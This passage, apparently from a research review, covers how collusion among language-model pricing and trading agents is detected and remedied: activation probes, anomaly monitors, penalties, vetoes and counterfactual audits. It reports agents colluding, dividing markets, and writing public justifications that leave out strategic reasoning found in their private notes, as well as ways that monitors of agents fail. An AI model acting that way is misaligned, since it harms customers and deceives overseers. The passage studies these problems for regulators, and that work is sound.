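The split avoids a false alarm when an unusual topic affects every agent. But it needs honest agents for comparison, so it would find nothing in a market where every seller colludes. Rose and colleagues found that no method was best in every test.

On the main test, the best methods reached an AUROC of 1.00 with all four language models tested. The researchers then applied the same probes, without retraining, to a card game in which colluders hid signals in ordinary conversation, and the best method for each model scored 0.99 or 1.00. Claude Sonnet, reading only the conversation, caught 11 of the 20 colluding groups, even after seeing examples of collusion from the main test. This is the best evidence that internal states can reveal coordination that a reader of the text would miss.

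Detection was weaker on six further types of task, including a pump-and-dump scheme, in which agents talk up a share and then sell it. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best method caught only 38% of the collusion across these tasks. There were only 36 honest runs, so a single false alarm would have exceeded that rate.

Rose and colleagues also tried the probes on a task in which nobody had told the agents to collude. Pairs of agents approved each other's work without being able to check it properly. The best method had an AUROC of 0.73, and three of the five methods did no better than guessing. A language model that read the agents' explanations found an admission of collusion in only two of 229 cases. Rose and colleagues note that some approvals may have been poor judgement rather than deliberate collusion.

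Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, built a detector called AcMAS that works more like the anomaly detectors in trade surveillance. It averages the internal states of agents behaving normally and measures how far each new response departs from that average:

$$\delta=1-\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}\cdot\mu$$

Here $h$ is the agent's internal state at the end of its response, and $\mu$ is the average of the normal states after scaling each to length 1. The system raises an alarm when $\delta$ exceeds 0.12. It needs only about 50 normal examples to work well. The check adds roughly 0.2% to the model's response time, so it is fast enough to run before an order leaves the firm.

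Recall was between 92% and 95%, with a false-alarm rate of 4% to 7%. If those rates held in a market, an honest agent making 1,000 decisions a day would trigger 40 to 70 false alarms daily. The misconduct in these tests also differed from collusion, because attackers had planted misleading instructions or false information in agents that answered questions and used software tools. Two pricing agents that drifted towards high prices through ordinary reasoning might not look abnormal, especially if they were already colluding when the firm collected its normal examples.

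*A Push Down the Mountain*, which studied a setting closer to a market, found about 20 internal features (recurring patterns of activation) that separated trading agents that went along with the collusive request from those that did not. A monitor could raise an alarm whenever these features are active, but whether it could tell misconduct from legitimate trading is untested. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) found that the two earlier detectors respond mostly to the instruction to collude rather than the decision to do so, which is a more basic reason to doubt them.

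At least one bank is exploring monitors of this kind. Mannix (2026), in *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue*, reports on a research system that "reads the mind" of language-model agents and flags those about to do something risky. The system targets risky conduct, which is a broader category than illegal conduct and which a bank has its own reasons to prevent.

### Who could run these monitors

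The firm that deploys an agent usually has the agent's messages, notes and orders. It can also record internal states if it runs an openly available model on its own computers. If it uses a developer's model over the internet, it normally receives only text, and some developers provide a summary of the reasoning instead of the full chain of thought.

Probing a substitute model can only partly make up for being unable to see a trading model's internal states. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) studied agents that ran on a model whose internal states the researchers could not see. The researchers gave the same market information to a smaller open model and probed that instead. This slightly improved their predictions of which positions would be liquidated, meaning forcibly closed after heavy losses. But the smaller model's internal states cannot show what the trading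 model intended.

The developer of a model can read the text the model writes and its internal states. If the developer serves several competing sellers, it could also compare their agents. But it would be searching its customers' confidential plans for evidence against them. Idowu and colleagues propose separate overseer agents that have no stake in the rewards of the agents they watch. These overseers would read an agent's messages, its requests to other software and changes to its stored memory, and could slow the agent down or refer a case to a person. A firm that runs its own overseer still has a stake, because it profits from high prices.

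A market regulator usually sees orders and prices but not an agent's reasoning or internal states. It can demand logs once it has grounds for suspicion. If a firm has kept the exact model and everything the agent read, an investigator could also rerun the model and record its internal states. This depends on good record-keeping, but *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of ways to oversee trading agents, found that record-keeping was among the least-studied topics, along with audits and examinations by supervisors.

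Collusion creates a further problem because each firm's records show only one side of it. The NARCBench monitor had access to all four agents. If rival sellers pooled their agents' reasoning to give a monitor the same access, they would be sharing their pricing plans with each other, which could itself break cartel law. Firms could instead run probes privately and send a regulator only the suspicion scores, which are all that several of NARCBench's methods need. But each model needs its own probe, so scores from sellers using different models would not be directly comparable. The regulator would also have to verify that each firm had run the probe honestly.

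## The case for changing the market instead of relying on detection

Every monitor described so far has to distinguish collusion from conduct that resembles it. Some researchers therefore want authorities to put less effort into detection and more into changing the conditions that keep prices high, such as the number of sellers and what they can see of each other.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that high prices harm customers whatever process produced them, and that firms using language models cannot fully explain how a model arrives at a price. A remedy that changes the market doesn't need that explanation, and it can also work where there is no offence to prosecute.

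### Tools built for human cartels

Idowu and colleagues sort the tools authorities use against human cartels into five groups: sanctions, leniency and whistleblowing, monitoring and auditing, market design, and governance. They propose a version of each for AI agents but did not test any. Apart from monitoring, the tools that don't depend on anyone's knowledge or intent carry over best to AI agents.

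Sanctions make collusion less profitable than compliance. In Australia, a court fined the waste company Bingo A\$30 million for a price-fixing cartel and banned its former chief executive from managing companies for five years. Such a ban would not deter an AI agent, but a designer can subtract a penalty from the agent's reward. In one simulation that Idowu and colleagues describe, collusion between Q-learning programs fell towards zero as the penalty for pricing above the market average grew.

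The firm, rather than the authority, controls an agent's reward. A fine therefore changes the agent's prices only if somebody at the firm then changes the agent's instructions, or if the fine appears in the profit figures the agent uses. Banning the agent would achieve little, because the firm could alter the model slightly and redeploy it as a new one. Sanctions have to fall on the firm, whose identity is harder to change.

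Leniency programs are harder to apply to AI agents. The first cartel member to confess escapes punishment, which gives each member a reason to confess before the others. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a European cartel. Leniency still works when people agree on prices and use software to carry out the agreement. But if agents have learned to coordinate by themselves, the firms' employees may not know there is anything to confess. Agents rewarded for reporting each other might also file false reports, which would be hard to check.

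A proposal by the economist Banerjee, which Idowu and colleagues discuss, does not require a confession. An authority promises to top up the revenue of the first seller to cut its price, but only if its rivals then cut theirs to punish it. In the standard pricing game, a seller that cuts its price loses about 0.11 per period in the price war that follows. If the authority covers that loss, the threat of a price war no longer deters price cuts, and in theory the authority never has to pay. The authority would have to set the payment carefully, or sellers could stage price wars to collect it.

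Of the remedies for collusion between human-run firms, market design carries over best to AI agents. In a sealed-bid auction, a cartel member can undercut the agreed price and win before the others can respond. In 2016 the European Commission got container shipping lines to stop announcing price rises they had not committed to, because the announcements let them signal to each other. In France, three mobile operators had avoided offering cheap plans until a fourth entered in 2012 and forced them to launch budget brands. A platform could similarly delay the price data it gives to AI agents, or bring in new sellers.

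Governance covers a firm's own procedures. For example, Idowu and colleagues suggest that the team tuning an agent for profit should not also set its monitor's alarm thresholds. Some procedures designed for people are less effective when applied to AI agents. Bidders for public contracts often sign a certificate that they set their bids independently, and prosecutors can act if it is false. But a firm could sign in good faith, unaware that its agent had learned to coordinate with other bidders.

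### More sellers and more varied sellers

Keppo and colleagues begin with a model of two sellers that collude until one notices the other cheating, after which both charge the competitive price for good. Let $g$ be the one-period gain from cheating, $l$ the profit that each seller loses in every later period, and $\rho$ the chance that the rival notices. Collusion lasts only if each seller gives the next period's profit a weight, relative to today's, of at least

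$$\bar{\delta}=\frac{g}{g+\rho\,l}$$

In the standard pricing game, $g$ is about 0.07 and $l$ about 0.11. For collusion to last, a seller must value next period's profit at least 39% as much as today's if the rival always notices a price cut, and at least 72% as much if the rival notices only one time in four. Collusion should therefore weaken when one seller is impatient or cannot see the other's prices.

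To test this, Keppo and colleagues ran the standard game with agents built on a version of DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model. Each condition had ten runs of up to 1,000 periods. They made an agent impatient by telling it to value only immediate profit.

| Two sellers | Average price | Rise above 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient, with the same data | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 10% |
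| Only one sees its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Language model and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 2% |
| Language model and a Q-learning program that still learns | 1.58 | 8% |
| Larger and smaller language model | 1.78 | 21% |

The results fit the model, although the prices in the two Q-learning rows are somewhat low because those rows record only the cheaper seller's price in the final period. A difference in model size hardly mattered. The larger model set a high price early, and the smaller one learned to follow it.

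Adding sellers also helped, but less than it first appears. Keppo and colleagues report that prices were 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. These percentages understate the gap because they are all based on the competitive price for two sellers, and the competitive price falls as more sellers join the market. The next table uses the competitive price for each number of sellers.

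| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 15% |

When three sellers competed, they charged the full monopoly price. Five sellers never settled on a common price within 1,000 periods, but even the lowest price at the end was well above the competitive level. On this evidence, an authority that added a third seller to a market of two could make matters worse.

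Variety was also less effective with a newer model. Pairs of patient GPT-5-mini agents charged 2.31 on average, far above the monopoly price of 1.92. The average fell to 2.00 when one agent was impatient and to 2.09 when only one could see past prices. Customers gained from the lower prices, but so did the sellers, because a price of 2.31 drives so many customers away. If both sellers charged the average price, the collusion index would be only about 0.14 for the matched pair, and 0.96 and 0.83 for the mixed pairs. Each pairing was run only five times.

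*How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports that giving agents less information about rivals' prices does not automatically make them compete. The same model may price competitively in one deployment and not in another. The paper still suggests that platforms give agents delayed or averaged data, since this can change how likely high prices are. The number of sellers may also be a misleading measure of competition if their agents do not decide independently.

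### Published rules with penalties

Some researchers have instead tried to make high prices unprofitable. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) used a market in which two language-model agents each decide how much of two goods to produce. The agents tend to divide the market, each taking over one good. The researchers graded each run by how much the agents specialised and how concentrated the supply of each good became, compared with competition.

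The market ran 90 times under each of three conditions. The first had no rules, and the second added a written ban on collusion to the agents' instructions. In the third, an ordinary program without a language model watched production and applied a published list of penalties. These began with a warning, rose to fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and could end in the firm's suspension. The agents read their status every round and could return to good standing by competing.

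Severe market division occurred in 50% of runs without rules, 44% with the written ban and 6% with penalties. The penalties reduced it for all three models tested and for all three pairs of models from different companies. These mixed pairs divided the market about as much as identical pairs, which is further evidence that using different suppliers is not enough to prevent collusion.

The program based its penalties partly on the same two measures that the researchers used to grade the runs, so agents could improve their grade by avoiding the patterns those measures detect, without competing harder in other ways. Total profits fell by 16%, but fines accounted for part of the drop. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, but its false-alarm rate is unknown because the experiment included no firms known to be competing.

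Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested penalties in the standard pricing game, using DeepSeek-V3.1 and the profit wording from Fish and colleagues. With no regulator, a version of the collusion index based on prices averaged 0.57. A warning that an authority was monitoring the market reduced it to 0.24. It fell to 0.08 when the researcher silently deducted expected damages from each agent's profit:

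$$\tilde{\pi}=\pi-\phi X$$

Here $\phi$ is the chance of detection, which rises with the market price, and $X$ is the seller's accumulated overcharge. The agents saw only the reduced profit, and their plans gave no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator. The deterrent worked because it reduced the profit that the agents were trying to increase. A real firm would have to deduct expected damages itself, and it has little reason to do so unless it expects to pay them. Whoever calculates the deduction also needs to know the competitive price, which authorities seldom do.

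The size of a penalty should depend on the harm. Garra cites a model by Harrington in which a fixed fine leaves a cartel's long-run price unchanged, whereas damages that grow with the overcharge reduce it.

In another condition, a third seller charged random prices around 1.47. The agents' average price fell to 1.33, below the competitive level for that market, even though they faced no penalty. Garra points out that the third seller must be a real participant that takes customers, so this is much more than light regulation. Each condition had only seven runs, and all used the same model.

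Instructions alone have unpredictable effects. When Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, prices fell almost to cost in three of four pairings. But in the market-division experiment, the same model colluded more under a written ban, and *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* found that such instructions either made little difference or led to higher prices. The paper proposes requiring models to pass a behavioural test before they may make market decisions, though it acknowledges that a good test will be difficult to design.

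Jain and Kiran (2025), in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, propose that firms disclose their agents' instructions and test different wordings in simulated markets before deployment. In their small experiment, two agents told to be efficient completely divided a market after two rounds, while agents told to outperform their rival took five rounds to partially divide one. A ban on collusive instructions would not have covered either instruction.

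### Stopping a price before it takes effect

A platform could also check each price before customers see it. *Oversight is Not Compliance* (Anto and Vazquez, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026) tested this in a repeated pricing game with two sellers, comparing passive logging, a single request to revise a price, and a veto. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-Chat V3 or GPT-5.4 mini.

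Anto and Vazquez estimate that the veto lowered their index of excess pricing by 0.89 and the request for a revision lowered it by 0.46, but which of the two worked better depended on the model. The veto brought Claude's prices to the competitive level, and the revision request pushed DeepSeek's below it. GPT-5.4 mini's prices stayed above that level under all three interventions.

The agents' private notes suggest a reason. DeepSeek treated the price limit as a target to overshoot, and GPT-5.4 mini treated it as a ceiling to stay just below. Claude described the lower price in its notes as its own discovery about the market. A limit set slightly too high could therefore become the going price for one model and have little lasting effect on another.

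Besides these notes, each agent gave a public justification for its prices and filled in a structured disclosure flag. The public justifications left out strategic reasoning that appeared in the notes, and even the notes did not make the strategy clear. The flag was the clearest of the three records, but none of them reliably showed how an agent had understood the rule. A platform would therefore have to judge an intervention by the prices that follow it, test each model separately, and repeat the test whenever a developer updates a model.

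### California's AB 325 and similar laws

Legislators can also restrict the tools that firms use to coordinate, as California did with AB 325, which has been in force since 1 January 2026. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) reports that a companion law, SB 763, raised criminal penalties for companies to \$6 million and added civil penalties of up to \$1 million.

The current text of California's law, in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 16729* (2026), prohibits using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or while coercing someone else to adopt the price it recommends. The definition, quoted in Troutman Pepper Locke's *Algorithmic accountability*, covers any method that two or more persons use and that draws on competitor data to influence a price or other commercial term.

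That definition could include a language-model agent that several sellers use, and it does not require the competitor data to be secret. The prohibitions are much narrower. Two sellers that independently install agents have neither conspired nor coerced anyone if those agents then settle on high prices. Legislators dropped a provision in an earlier draft that would have banned algorithms that rely on competitors' nonpublic data, according to Morgan Lewis' *California clarifies antitrust pleading standard* (2025).

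The procedural change may matter more. Paul, Weiss' *California restricts use of common pricing algorithms* explains that a federal complaint must include facts that tend to rule out independent action by the firms. Under AB 325, a complaint need only make a conspiracy plausible. More cases could then reach discovery, where plaintiffs can demand an agent's instructions and logs. Plaintiffs would still need such evidence to win.

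Other measures are narrower. Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith note in *AB 325 and SB 763* that New York's law concerns pricing software for residential rents. The US Justice Department's settlement with RealPage, which supplies rent-setting software to landlords, targeted the use of competitors' nonpublic data. Keppo and colleagues see support for this approach in their results, but in their experiment only one of the two sellers lost access to its rival's prices. A rule that applied to every seller might have a different effect.

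### Why penalties still need detection

Supporters of detection reply that fines and leniency work only if firms expect to be caught. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues themselves state the condition for deterrence as

$$pS\ \ge\ \Delta\pi$$

where $p$ is the chance that evidence leads to a penalty, $S$ is the size of the penalty and $\Delta\pi$ is the extra profit from collusion. If collusion is worth \$1 million to a firm and the chance of a penalty is 50%, a fine of \$2 million is enough. At 5% the fine must be \$20 million, which might bankrupt the firm. Leniency depends on the same chance. MAN had a reason to confess only because it could otherwise have faced the fine.

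Structural changes do not depend on this threat, but an authority still has to decide which markets to change and then check whether prices fell. The UK authority's screening could help with both. In the experiments, researchers knew the competitive price, so they could see at once whether a remedy had worked.

Sceptics can answer that this is an easier kind of detection. The program that fined firms for dividing the market looked only at production, not at what the agents intended. But penalties based on outcomes alone come close to price regulation, and they could punish a firm whose high prices have an innocent cause. SCOCAblog's *The limits of competition regulation in an AI-driven market* describes a more general objection from the Chicago School of antitrust, which holds that too little regulation is better than too much and would leave tacit collusion alone.

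Remedies also differ in how much harm they do when applied by mistake. In the earlier example of a screen applied to 1,000 markets, only 14% of the alarms were correct. Fining the sellers in every flagged market would be indefensible, but delaying the price data their agents receive would do much less harm to innocent sellers.

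## Do prices show whether agents are colluding?

Most of the experiments described so far use prices or profits as evidence of collusion, but this evidence can be misleading in two ways. Sellers may charge high prices even though nobody would punish a price cut. Bidders may also compete less than they seem to, even though each bidder's bids look normal on their own.

### High prices that nobody enforces

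Collusion needs the prospect of punishment for cheating, but learning software can settle on a high price without that prospect. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025) explain how in *Learning to Charge More*. A Q-learning program revises its estimate of what a price will earn only after charging that price. Suppose all the estimates start at zero and, by chance, both programs try only the high price while experimenting. The estimate for the high price rises, while the estimate for undercutting stays at zero even though undercutting would have earned more. Both programs then charge the high price indefinitely.

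Chica and colleagues prove that this happens with positive probability and calculate a lower bound for it. The bound depends on an extreme run of luck, so it gives little idea of how often real programs would get stuck. The proof also works for the competitive price, so chance can lock in either outcome. Under other conditions, the same learning process produces programs that do punish price cuts. An investigator who knows a seller uses Q-learning therefore still doesn't know whether a threat supports its prices.

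To tell whether agents are colluding, an investigator has to know how a seller would have responded if a rival had cut its price. Past prices are a poor guide to this. Fish and colleagues measured how closely an agent's price followed its rival's previous price, and Garra treats their results as a sign that the agents set prices partly to avoid retaliation. But a seller that maximizes only its current profit also lowers its price after a rival does, because the rival's cut has taken some of its customers.

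In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Hieu Tran and Hong Yu repeated this measurement with gpt-oss-20b, an openly available OpenAI model, after telling it to ignore future profits. Such an agent has no reason to punish a rival, but its price still moved by 0.21 for each 1.00 change in its rival's previous price, twice the figure for GPT-4.

### Forcing one agent to cheat

Tran and Yu propose an audit that creates the missing price cut. They pause a simulated market and copy all of it, including the agents, their notes and the price history. In the copy, they force one agent to cut its price for one period. They then let both versions continue and compare the rival's prices between them.

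Calvano and colleagues had already forced price cuts on their Q-learning programs, which always responded the same way to the same situation. A language model's output is partly random, so two copies of a market would differ even if nobody cut a price. Tran and Yu therefore use the same random draws in both copies. In trial runs without a forced change, rivals in the two copies acted identically in 94% to 98% of cases when the model ran on the researchers' own computers, but in only 23% to 45% when it ran through OpenAI's service, which does not guarantee identical draws. These mismatches make the results noisier but do not bias them.

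The main measurement is how far the rival follows the cut:

$$\text{response}=\frac{p_r-p_r'}{p_d-p_d'}$$

Here $p_d$ is the price of the agent that cheats, $p_r$ is its rival's price one period later, and the prime marks prices in the copy. Suppose both sellers charge 1.81 and the researchers force one of them down to 1.63 in the copy. If the rival then charges 1.63 in the copy and 1.81 in the original, the response is 0.18 divided by 0.18, or one per unit.

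A seller lowering its price after a rival does so does not by itself show punishment. In the standard pricing game, the most profitable price for a single period is about 1.62 when the rival charges 1.81 and about 1.54 when the rival charges 1.63. A seller with no interest in punishing anyone would therefore lower its own price by about 0.43 for each unit of this cut. Tran and Yu calculate such a baseline for each test and look for responses clearly above it.

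They also ask whether the price cut was profitable. The next table gives the cheater's profit in this example, assuming it returns to 1.81 after one period.

| Period | Nobody cheats | Rival ignores the cut | Rival matches it once |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cut | 0.328 | 0.367 | 0.367 |
| The period after | 0.328 | 0.328 | 0.230 |

The cheater gains 0.04 at first but loses 0.10 in the next period if its rival matches the cut, so even one period of matching makes this cut unprofitable.

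### Checks on the audit

Tran and Yu used placebos, agents that cannot be colluding, to show how the results look without a threat. One kind of placebo is a seller told to maximise only the current period's profit. Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, cut its price by 0.51 for each unit a rival cut, more than the baseline. But it still cut by 0.48 per unit when told to ignore the future, so the response was probably a habit.

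Another check changes the currency unit by multiplying all prices and costs by ten, as if a shop had started quoting prices in dimes instead of dollars. The prices of a seller that weighs profits and threats should end up at the same point between the competitive and monopoly levels, but those of a seller that follows a rule of thumb may shift.

One small model that Tran and Yu trained against copies of itself always charged its cost plus about 0.50. When its cost was 1, it charged about 1.50, close to the competitive price of 1.47. In a currency where its cost was 10, the competitive price was 14.73, but the model charged only about 10.50. It had looked like a sensible competitor only because its fixed markup happened to be close to the competitive markup in the original currency.

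The researchers also tested whether the audit could detect punishment. They told another Alibaba model, Qwen3-8B, to hold the monopoly price and respond to any price cut with a period at the competitive price. The audit measured a response of 1.72, and the cut lost money. In a simulated financial market where traders could see only the total flow of orders, the audit could not reliably detect even punishment that the researchers had instructed, so a negative result in such a market is weak evidence that there was no punishment.

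### Who punished price cuts

Q-learning programs in the pricing game looked like genuine colluders. When a rival cheated by cutting its price, they cut theirs by 1.3 times as much, and the cheater lost money. But they also cut their prices by almost as much when a rival raised its price. They seem to react to any departure from the usual prices, which deters cheating but is cruder than punishing only cheaters.

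Q-learning traders reached an index of 0.86, close to the level of a full cartel, but they did not respond when another trader cheated, and cheating was profitable. This fits Dou, Goldstein and Ji's finding that biased learning can make traders too cautious without any threat of punishment.

Tran and Yu trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, to earn profit against scripted rivals. One rival always copied the model's previous price, so it matched any cut one period later. The model trained against it learned to keep its price high. Another rival undercut the monopoly price by 10% to 25% in about half of the periods, and the model trained against it learned to match the cuts.

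Tran and Yu then paired each trained model with a copy of itself. The table shows the first run of each kind. The last column gives the cheater's gain or loss over nine periods, as a multiple of one period's competitive profit.

| Model trained against | Price | Profit compared with competition | Response to a 10% cut | Cheater's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival that copied its price | 2.00 | 1.50 times | 0.00 | +0.39 |
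| A rival that cheated | 2.00 | 1.49 times | 1.00 | −0.18 |

Both pairs captured about 96% of the extra profit available to a monopoly, and nobody could tell them apart by their prices. In the pair trained against the copying rival, either seller could have undercut the other without consequences, but neither did. In the other pair, a seller that cut its price by 10% would have lost money. When the researchers put one model of each kind in the same market, the audit correctly identified the one that punished price cuts.

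This enforcement was fragile, appearing in four of the nine runs against the cheating rival, and only narrowly in two of those. In three more runs, the sellers charged high prices and matched cuts, but cheating was still profitable. In the remaining two, the copies pushed each other's prices down to cost or below. Even in the run shown in the table, cuts of 5% or less were profitable. With so few runs, the true share of enforcing pairs could be from 14% to 79%.

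Tran and Yu did not train any of these models to run a cartel. The enforcement was a side effect of learning to deal with a cheat, and it produced a cartel only when the model interacted with a copy of itself. Competing firms could create the same situation by buying the same pricing agent.

The researchers also audited nine language models that played the pricing game with instructions but no special training. Only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It matched a 10% cut in full, compared with a baseline response of 0.37 per unit of the cut, but it reached stable cartel-like prices in only two of eight runs.

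Tran and Yu then rebuilt one of those two runs and changed the goal so that only the current period's profit counted. The model had the same price history and the same written plan to match cuts, yet its response fell to 0.40, about the baseline for that price. GPT-5.2's matching therefore depended on its goal, and one sentence in its instructions was enough to stop it.

Many of the other models priced differently when the currency units changed. Microsoft's Phi-4 set prices 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level in the original units, but slightly below the competitive level when the researchers multiplied the units by ten. A change of units would not have ended real collusion, so flagging the first result as collusion would have been a false alarm.

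These findings do not show that language models are unlikely to collude. The trained models were tiny, every market had few participants and simple rules, and Tran and Yu tested frontier pricing agents only from OpenAI. GPT-5.2 was the most capable model in the pricing tests, so punishment may become more common as models improve. The audit could also miss a threat that only a long or very large price cut would trigger.

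### Whether buyers should care

High prices hurt customers just as much whether or not the sellers would have punished a rival for charging less. Some researchers therefore define collusion by its outcome. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), for example, uses the term "algorithmic collusion" for any prices above the competitive level.

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* also suggests widening the definition. In that paper, one seller leads its rival to high prices by drawing its own prices from a fixed probability distribution. In numerical tests, prices were still about 74% of the monopoly level or more. Both sellers gain, so neither has a strong reason to change. An audit like Tran and Yu's would probably find no punishment.

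Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, replies that this outcome is neither competitive nor collusive. Collusion requires choices by at least two parties, and here only the seller with fixed probabilities fails to compete. The other seller does the best it can against prices it cannot influence. If that counted as collusion, an honest seller would have no way to avoid the charge. Hartline still wants regulators to act against the seller that manipulates the market, and also against sellers that set high prices out of carelessness, because manipulation and carelessness may be hard to distinguish.

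Hartline's distinction is better for deciding who is liable, while the broader definition is better for deciding which markets need attention. An authority that only wants lower prices would still benefit from knowing whether a threat exists, because the remedies differ. Hiding rivals' past prices can weaken a threat, as in the model that Keppo and colleagues use, but it would not affect agents that have simply learned to charge twice their cost. One seller with better software could undercut such agents and bring prices down, because they would not punish it.

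### Normal prices from bidders who are not independent

Prices can also make a market look more competitive than it is. Xu and colleagues prove in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* that a test examining one bidder at a time may be unable to detect dependence between bidders, no matter how much data it uses.

A seller who accepts the highest bid can earn less when the bids depend on each other. Suppose each of two bidders is equally likely to bid any amount between \$0 and \$100. The highest bid averages about \$67 if they bid independently and \$50 if they always bid the same amount. Each bidder's own bids have the same average and spread in both cases, so an investigator has to compare the two bidders' records to detect the dependence.

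Firms that use the same language model might become dependent in this way without any agreement. To measure the effect, Xu and colleagues had 20 models from 19 developers bid in simulated auctions. They deployed each model three times with different instructions, to create 60 agents, and ran 200 rounds at each of several settings. They then removed the part of each bid that was predictable from public facts about the order, such as its size and urgency. The residual correlation is the correlation between the remaining parts of two agents' bids.

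At one standard setting, the average residual correlation was 0.053 between deployments of the same model and 0.0001 between different models. When the researchers adjusted for only two of the six public facts, the figures were 0.110 and 0.023. Part of the apparent dependence therefore came from deployments reacting to the same information.

The average effect is small but real, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.030 to 0.078. Over 200 rounds, two independent agents would often show a correlation of 0.1 in either direction by chance, so an investigator could not detect an effect this small by examining a single pair. The average varied among developers, from −0.05 to 0.17. Many of the models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, were old or small by current standards, and newer models could behave differently.

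The dependence weakened as the researchers raised the sampling temperature, which makes a model's output more random, and had disappeared by 1.0. Xu and colleagues suggest that regulators could require a minimum temperature, though this would also make each firm's bids more erratic.

### Honest bidders who already bid alike

An authority can avoid the basic limitation by comparing bidders in pairs. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, a pairwise test reliably detected dependence that tests of single bidders missed. Cartel screens for public tenders also compare bidders with each other. Pairwise results can be hard to interpret, however, because honest bidders may resemble each other too.

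Xu and colleagues measured this resemblance in auctions on Ethereum, a public blockchain. Businesses called builders assemble transactions into blocks and bid to have their blocks added to the chain. The data covered 24 days, 39 builders and 77,684 bids.

To flag no more than 5% of honest pairs, a screen needs a threshold higher than the correlation of 95% of those pairs. If honest builders bid independently, a threshold of about 0.03 would be enough for a long record, even allowing for the number of pairs. In the Ethereum data, the threshold had to be 0.81 after the researchers removed pairs known to share an operator. It fell to 0.50 when they also removed pairs that submitted their bids at nearly the same time. They report the range because they could not confirm that these additional pairs shared an operator.

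A longer record would not solve the problem. For one fixed group of 55 pairs, Xu and colleagues increased the number of shared rounds from 100 to 3,000. The correlation that chance could explain fell from 0.15 to 0.03, but the level a screen would have to exceed fell only from 0.91 to 0.89. The extra rounds made the estimates more precise, but honest builders still bid alike.

Some of the pairs that a screen for collusion would have flagged first were innocent. In five of them, the correlation was as high as 0.992 and the two bidders almost never outbid each other, but each pair belonged to one operator using several identities, which is lawful.

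The correlation of 0.053 between deployments of one model is about a tenth of the lower threshold, so such a screen would not detect it. Dependence that weak would also cost sellers little, but stronger dependence could be expensive and still go undetected. Xu and colleagues estimate that sellers would lose about 0.5% of their revenue to two bidders just below the 0.50 threshold, and 4.6% to a group of five.

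It is unclear how well these thresholds apply to AI bidders. Ethereum builders do not use language models to bid, so the study combines an effect from one setting with a threshold from another. Pairs also count as "honest" if nobody has linked them to misconduct or a common operator. If some of them were colluding, the true threshold for honest bidders would be lower.

### Counting independent decision-makers

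Xu and colleagues conclude that authorities should count how many independent decision-makers a market has, instead of trying to separate conspirators from lawful bidders that look the same. They tried this on one day of Ethereum data, using the Herfindahl index, a common measure of concentration:

$$H=\sum_i s_i^2$$

where $s_i$ is the share of the time that bidder $i$ held the leading bid. Dividing 1 by $H$ gives the number of equally successful bidders that would produce the same concentration.

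| What counts as one bidder | Number | Herfindahl index | Equivalent number of equal bidders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each bidding identity | 40 | 0.066 | 15 |
| Each operator known from two sets of labels | 23 | 0.228 | 4.4 |
| Known operators, plus groups that bid alike | 20 | 0.278 | 3.6 |

A market that seems to have 15 equal competitors is about as concentrated as one with four. Knowing this would be valuable to an authority reviewing a merger or redesigning an auction, and establishing it requires no evidence about anyone's intentions.

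The counts are rough because the labels covered only half of the builders active that day. Bid correlations identified pairs of builders with the same operator well (AUROC 0.95), but the known pairs came from only six operators, and the plausible range is 0.75 to 0.99. Grouping builders by their bids alone was unreliable. At one setting, it split a single operator into several bidders and merged two operators with separate labels.

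A more basic weakness is that this method counts owners. Two unrelated firms using the same language model would count as two operators, and a correlation of 0.053 is far too weak to group them by behaviour, so the count would miss the kind of dependence that motivated the study. To include it, an authority would have to ask bidders which models they use and decide how much a shared model reduces their independence.

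Private plaintiffs have claimed that competitors made an unlawful agreement when they adopted a pricing algorithm from the same outside company. *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement* (Harrington, 2024) develops a test for such claims based on the firms' decisions to adopt the software.

### Who has the necessary data

Each method needs different records, and no single organisation usually has them all.

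| Question | Data needed | Who usually has them |
|---|---|---|
| Are prices above the competitive level? | Prices, costs and customers' responses to other prices | Anyone can see posted prices; sellers know their own costs and sales |
| Would a rival punish a price cut? | Working copies of the agents, with their instructions, notes and price history, and a realistic simulated market | Each seller and its software supplier |
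| Do bidders depend on each other? | Every bidder's bids under a lasting identity, and the public information available at the time | The auction operator, exchange or procurement authority |
| How many independent decision-makers are there? | The same bids, plus records of ownership and of the models in use | Auction operators, company registers, bidders and AI developers |

Procurement authorities and exchanges could start comparing bidders now. Ethereum is unusual because its bids are public and linked to lasting identities, so outside researchers can compare bidders there too.

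The forced-deviation audit would be harder to arrange. Tran and Yu estimate that it takes about as many model calls as the original simulation, so computing costs are unlikely to be the main obstacle. But the investigator would need access to the agents of at least two rival sellers, and in practice only a regulator could demand that. The regulator would also have to build a simulated market in which customers respond to prices roughly as real customers do.

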